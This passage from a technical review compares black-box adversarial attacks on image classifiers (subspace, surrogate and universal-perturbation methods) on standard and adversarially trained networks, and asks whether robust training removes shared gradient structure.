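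On ImageNet, the autoencoder needed 13,525 queries on average, only slightly fewer than the 14,229 for plain enlargement, so nearly all of the saving there seems to come from smoothness. Adversarial training moves gradients towards low frequencies, so a smooth subspace should hold more of a robust CIFAR-10 network's gradient than of a standard one's. AutoZOOM's advantage should then grow on the robust network, contrary to the hypothesis. Tu and colleagues' main experiments used only standard networks, so this remains untested.

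### A learned subspace on standard and robust targets

In their 2026 paper arguing for low-rank perturbations, Liu and colleagues also used the idea in attacks, including attacks on robust models. They computed a DenseNet-121's gradients on 9,000 auxiliary images and weighted each gradient by an attribution map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the model's decision. They then trained an autoencoder on the weighted gradients. The attacker draws random vectors from the autoencoder's small inner space and decodes them into search directions.

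Most of their tests use HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only attack that repeatedly estimates the direction of the decision boundary from the labels of random nearby points and steps along it. Instead of fixing a budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation it can find. This table shows the results with attribution maps from Grad-CAM, one of four methods that gave similar results. The last column is the accuracy left at an ℓ2 budget of 2, or at 4/255 for the two ℓ∞ models:

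| Target | Median distortion, ordinary → low-rank | Accuracy left, ordinary → low-rank |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ViT, standard | 1.63 → 1.07 | 39% → 20% |
| ImageNet EfficientNet, standard | 2.05 → 1.40 | 51% → 31% |
| Stanford Cars ResNet-34, standard | 2.94 → 2.51 | 73% → 59% |
| CUB-200 ResNet-50, standard | 2.64 → 0.82 | 66% → 20% |
| CUB-200 ResNet-50, TRADES | 2.95 → 0.88 | 74% → 24% |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, robust (ℓ∞) | 0.02 → 0.01 | 58% → 47% |
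| ImageNet WideResNet, robust (ℓ∞) | 0.04 → 0.03 | 76% → 59% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, the learned subspace helped as much against the TRADES model as against the standard one. It reduced the median distortion by a factor of 3.4 on the TRADES model and 3.2 on the standard one.

These ratios are more informative than success rates at a fixed budget because the margin cancels out. When both attacks use the same number of queries, each ratio reduces to the ratio of their cosine similarities with the gradient.

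In the linear model, the cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, so the subspace cuts the query count by a factor equal to the square of this ratio. For the standard CUB-200 model, that factor is 10.4, which agrees well with the one query comparison Liu and colleagues report for this model. The ordinary attack needed about 10,000 queries to bring accuracy down to 66%, and the low-rank attack needed fewer than 1,000. The same calculation gives a factor of 11 for the TRADES model and only a little over 2 for the two standard ImageNet models. Liu and colleagues give no query counts for the robust models, so the factor of 11 is inferred from the distortions.

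The TRADES model is barely harder to attack than the standard one, so this result is not strong evidence against the hypothesis. Under the low-rank attack, its median distortion is only 7% larger. Liu and colleagues trained it with a budget of 5, yet perturbations of length 0.88 fool it on half of the images. Either the training largely failed or the budget was on a different scale. They also attacked a standard ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200 from scratch, and the low-rank attack lowered its median distortion from 1.81 to 0.58. If the TRADES model also started from scratch, this is the fairer comparison, and the TRADES model's distortions are then about 1.5 times as large, which is still a small difference for adversarial training. TRADES training did not remove the subspace's advantage from this model, but a model with such small margins may have kept most of a standard model's gradient structure.

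The robust ImageNet models are a better test, although their distortions are rounded too heavily to give useful ratios. On the ResNet-18, which has ordinary adversarial training at 4/255, the ordinary attack fooled 42 of 100 images and the low-rank attack fooled 53. Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack fooled the corresponding model on 50.5% of a much larger sample. With only 100 images, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, so the low-rank attack apparently succeeded on almost every image that could be fooled at that budget. The low-rank attack also raised the number of fooled images from 24 to 41 on the robust WideResNet, from 61 to 80 on the standard ViT, and from 49 to 69 on the standard EfficientNet. The subspace therefore helped about as much on the robust ImageNet models as on the standard ones.

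The subspace came from a DenseNet-121 with ordinary training, so some structure useful against robust models must already exist in a standard model's gradients. But it may not be the kind of structure the hypothesis describes. Liu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the linear subspace that holds most of the variation in a set of vectors. They kept 9,024 components, about 6% of the input dimensions, and the attack did about as well as one with no subspace. In the linear model, the PCA subspace therefore held only about 6% of the target's squared gradient, no more than a random subspace of the same size.

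PCA was at a disadvantage here because it kept about as many components as there were images, so it must have retained much of the noise in the sample, and because the gradients came from a different model. A few hundred components might have worked better. Still, PCA should find a shared linear subspace if there is one, and it found nothing useful, even against a standard target. A convolutional decoder can also produce the same local pattern anywhere in the image, while a linear subspace needs a separate direction for each position. The useful structure may therefore be a preference for certain local shapes and smooth patches.

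The choice of auxiliary images supports this reading. When Liu and colleagues attacked the CUB-200 model trained from scratch, a subspace learned from gradients on photographs of faces gave a median distortion of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for general ImageNet photographs and 1.81 for the ordinary attack. Faces and birds have little in common beyond the low-level statistics of photographs, yet the face subspace still achieved most of the reduction in distortion. Liu and colleagues did not compare the autoencoder with smooth enlargement, as in AutoZOOM, which would show how much the autoencoder adds beyond smoothness.

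### Borrowing gradients from other models

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses search directions that change with the image. The attacker has a few reference models, picks one at random at each step, and computes its gradient at the current image. The attacker then uses two queries to test whether the target's loss rises or falls along that direction, and adds the direction to a running estimate of the gradient with the appropriate sign and weight. The attacker also switches off random parts of the reference model so that one model can supply many directions.

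Yan and colleagues arrived at this method after an experiment with random subspaces. On a standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a cap of 2,000 queries, a search in 500 random dimensions worked about as well as one in 2,000. They took this as a sign that the problem has a low intrinsic dimension. But a random subspace of 500 of the 3,072 dimensions captures about 40% of the gradient's length on average, even though it is chosen without any information about the gradient, and that is enough if the margins are small. Their comparison of random directions with reference gradients is better evidence of shared structure, because subspaces spanned by the reference gradients captured more of the target's gradient and led to fewer failed attacks.

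The baseline in the main experiments was the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which already exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels and successive gradients. Reference models trained on only 2,000 separate images cut the average number of queries on three standard CIFAR-10 networks by a third to a half. Training the reference models on the same data as the target helped much more. Without the random switching-off, the attack averaged 519 queries with the 2,000 separate images and 59 with the target's own 50,000 training images.

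They also attacked an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. The reference models were standard ResNets, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.05, and the cap was 10,000 queries:

| Inception v3 | Attack | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bandit attack | 887 | 222 | 4.2% |
| Standard | Subspace Attack | 462 | 96 | 1.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Bandit attack | 931 | 270 | 3.2% |
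| Ensemble adversarial training | Subspace Attack | 607 | 96 | 2.6% |

The reference gradients reduced the average number of queries by 35% on the defended network, compared with 48% on the undefended one, but they reduced the median by more on the defended network (64% compared with 57%). The advantage clearly survived, but the SignHunter results showed that this network is hardly robust against attackers who query it, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a PGD-trained target.

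A surrogate gradient can save many queries even when its cosine with the target's gradient is low. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) propose SWITCH, which steps along the surrogate's gradient and tries the opposite direction if the target's loss falls. On a standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet with an ℓ2 budget of 1, random directions succeeded on 81.8% of images after 751 queries on average. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average cosine was 0.117, and the attack succeeded on 97.4% after 103 queries. With a DenseNet-190, the cosine was 0.184, and the attack succeeded on 98.6% after 48 queries.

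An attacker would need about 42 random measurements to match a squared cosine of 0.117², and about 104 to match 0.184². The cosine doesn't fully explain the query counts, because attacks using two ResNeXt surrogates needed more queries than those using the DenseNet-190, even though the ResNeXts had higher cosines. In attacks on the WideResNet, the surrogate's direction was often useful but had the wrong sign, and SWITCH reversed it in about 60% of its steps.

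Ma and colleagues also tested three defended ResNet-50s on TinyImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. SWITCH fooled them on 80% to 93% of images, compared with 40% to 56% for a version that never reversed the surrogate's direction. But these defences compress or clean the image before classifying it, and none of the networks had adversarial training. The results show that a surrogate can remain useful through preprocessing, but not whether adversarial training changes the gradient's direction.

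An attacker whose surrogate is a poor match can also improve it during the attack. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, use each pair of queries as a training example. If a small change $\Delta$ raises the target's probability for the correct class from $p$ to $p'$, the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ of its own log-probability should predict a similar rise. They therefore adjust the surrogate to reduce

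$$\big(g_s \cdot \Delta - \gamma(\log p' - \log p)\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ corrects for the difference in scale between the two models. Yang and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on ImageNet, including on defended models. Their ℓ2 budget was generous, at 16.37, which is about the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. For robust targets, the method is interesting because it does not require the attacker to start with a surrogate that has the right gradient structure.

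### Standard and robust surrogates

If adversarial training only destroyed structure, no surrogate should be much use against a robust target. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard surrogates in their ImageNet attacks with robust ones. Attacks with a single surrogate used a standard or a robust WideResNet-101-2. BASES and TREMBA also had a robust Swin-B available. Each cell in this table shows the success rate in per cent with standard surrogates, then with robust ones, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Square Attack uses no surrogate and had a cap of 1,000 queries:

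| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust ConvNeXt-L | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 → 15.96 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 0.60 → 9.67 | 0.51 → 8.94 |
| BASES | 81.08 → 17.94 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.26 → 12.55 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 → 67.54 | 4.06 → 10.58 | 1.47 → 4.94 | 1.25 → 4.40 |
| Square Attack | 79.04 | 20.58 | 8.56 | 8.65 |

MI-FGSM is a ten-step gradient attack that averages over its past gradients. It computes one perturbation on the surrogate and tries it on the target without any search. With a robust surrogate, that single attempt fooled Swin-L slightly more often than Square Attack did with 1,000 queries. BASES did better than both with at most a few dozen queries. So surrogates can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs against a robust target, provided the surrogates are robust too.

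Against the standard target, switching to robust surrogates had the opposite effect, lowering the success rates of all three surrogate attacks. Standard networks seem to share gradient structure with each other, as do robust networks. Adversarial training therefore appears to have replaced the shared structure that surrogate attacks use in standard networks, rather than just removing it.

Similar training can't explain the whole gain. The Swin-B surrogate came from the same project as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L and had the same kind of training, which probably made BASES more effective on those two. BASES fooled each of them on nearly half as many images as AutoAttack did, but it fooled the ResNet-18 on only about a quarter as many. Even so, its success rate on the ResNet-18 rose fivefold. The MI-FGSM results involve only the robust WideResNet, which didn't come from the same project as any of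 the targets.

Comparing two attacks, LGV and GHOST, helps separate the effect of a surrogate's robustness from the effects of its architecture and starting weights, because both attacks started from the same robust WideResNet. LGV trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate and collects copies of the network along the way. After this training, the copies had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images but the robust Swin-L on only 1.6%. GHOST makes small random changes to the surrogate's connections without retraining it, and its modified networks kept 51.5% robust accuracy on average. They fooled the ResNet-50 on 18.0% of images and Swin-L on 8.2%. The match in robustness between surrogate and target therefore seems to matter more than the surrogate's architecture or starting weights.

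Djilani and colleagues also computed the loss gradients of each surrogate and target on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the cosine similarity between them. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. Part of this difference may arise because robust models have less noisy gradients, rather than because their gradients point in a different direction. If the stable parts of all gradients pointed the same way and the fluctuations were unrelated, the noise levels that Jiang and Chen measured would give a cosine of about 0.97 between two robust ResNet-50s and about 0.70 between a robust and a standard one.

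Noise of that size could explain moderately better transfer between robust networks, but hardly a tenfold increase. Larger margins don't explain it either, since each comparison uses the same target. On a robust ResNet-50 at 16/255, four times the usual budget, Square Attack did as well as on the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255, although it had twice as many queries. If a fourfold budget roughly makes up for the larger margins, surrogate attacks should recover as well, but those with standard surrogates did not. BASES reached only about a sixth of its success rate on the standard network at 4/255, and TREMBA a little over a third. The standard surrogates' directions were apparently wrong for the robust target, and a larger budget could not fix that. The comparison is loose, because a larger perturbation can also run into more curvature, but the remaining gap is very large.

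None of this shows that robust gradients are similar across images. BASES and MI-FGSM compute new gradients for every image, so they only need different models to have similar gradients on the same image. Perceptual alignment could produce this similarity by itself, because two networks whose gradients both trace the outline of a dog in a photograph will have similar gradients there, even if each network's gradient is very different for a photograph of a truck.

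TREMBA is a closer test of structure shared across images, because it learns its perturbation generator in advance. Robust surrogates improved it too, but far less than they improved BASES on the newer networks. On Swin-L, its success rate was only 4.4% with up to about 4,000 queries, about half of Square Attack's rate with 1,000. On the standard ResNet-50, TREMBA with standard surrogates did better than Square Attack. This fits the idea that robust networks agree on what matters in a given image but have less structure that an attacker can learn once and reuse. But this is only one attack with one set of training choices, and the learned subspace of Liu and colleagues still helped on robust ImageNet models.

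### Universal perturbations

A single perturbation that works on many images is the most direct use of a direction they have in common. Djilani and colleagues included universal perturbations among their 13 attacks and computed them on a standard WideResNet. The success rates below are for the same pair of ResNet-50s as before:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 8.9% | 1.0% |
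| 8/255 | 25.7% | 2.4% |
| 16/255 | 70.8% | 9.9% |

At any given budget, the perturbations fooled the standard network seven to eleven times as often as the robust one. This gap could reflect the loss of a shared direction, but larger margins could also explain it. The perturbations fooled the robust network at 16/255 about as often as the standard one at 4/255, and margins four times as large would produce that result even if the gradients had kept their directions. Universal perturbations computed on a robust surrogate still fooled the robust targets less than 1% of the time at 4/255. That budget is too small to be informative, since even the best-matched universal perturbation fooled the standard network on fewer than 10% of images.

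One can also train a network specifically against such perturbations. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, divide each training batch into groups and compute one perturbation for each group instead of one for each image. To first order, the worst shared ℓ2 perturbation raises the average loss of a group of $n$ images by

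$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big\|_2,$$

where $g_i$ is the loss gradient at image $i$. If all the gradients are identical, this is ε times the length of one gradient. If they have equal lengths and are perpendicular, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or 8 for a group of 64. Shared training therefore puts most pressure on the part of the gradient that the images have in common, while ordinary adversarial training, with groups of one, penalises each gradient's full length.

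Mummadi and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training protects better against universal perturbations than against perturbations made for each image, which still succeed on a substantial share of inputs. Their shared version of adversarial training gives a better trade-off between robustness to universal perturbations and accuracy on clean images. Universal perturbations strong enough to fool the hardened networks were clearly visible and showed patterns of the target scene.

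Larger margins alone predict that adversarial training will protect better against universal perturbations than against those made for individual images, so this difference need not mean that training removes common directions first. A universal perturbation, like a single good guess from a surrogate, has only a modest cosine with most gradients, so it soon fails as margins grow. A perturbation made for an individual image can still succeed because its cosine with that image's gradient can be close to 1.

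A network with shared training would still be useful for a query experiment, because the training targets the common part of the gradient more than the margin of each image. If score-based attacks needed many more queries against it than against a standard network with similar margins, the loss of common directions would be the likely cause. If they needed about the same number, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. However, the training could miss some of the structure. If half of the images have a gradient $v$ and the other half have $-v$, the average is zero and shared training has nothing to penalise. An attacker who knows $v$ can still find the right sign for each image with a query or two, much as SWITCH does when it reverses a surrogate's gradient.
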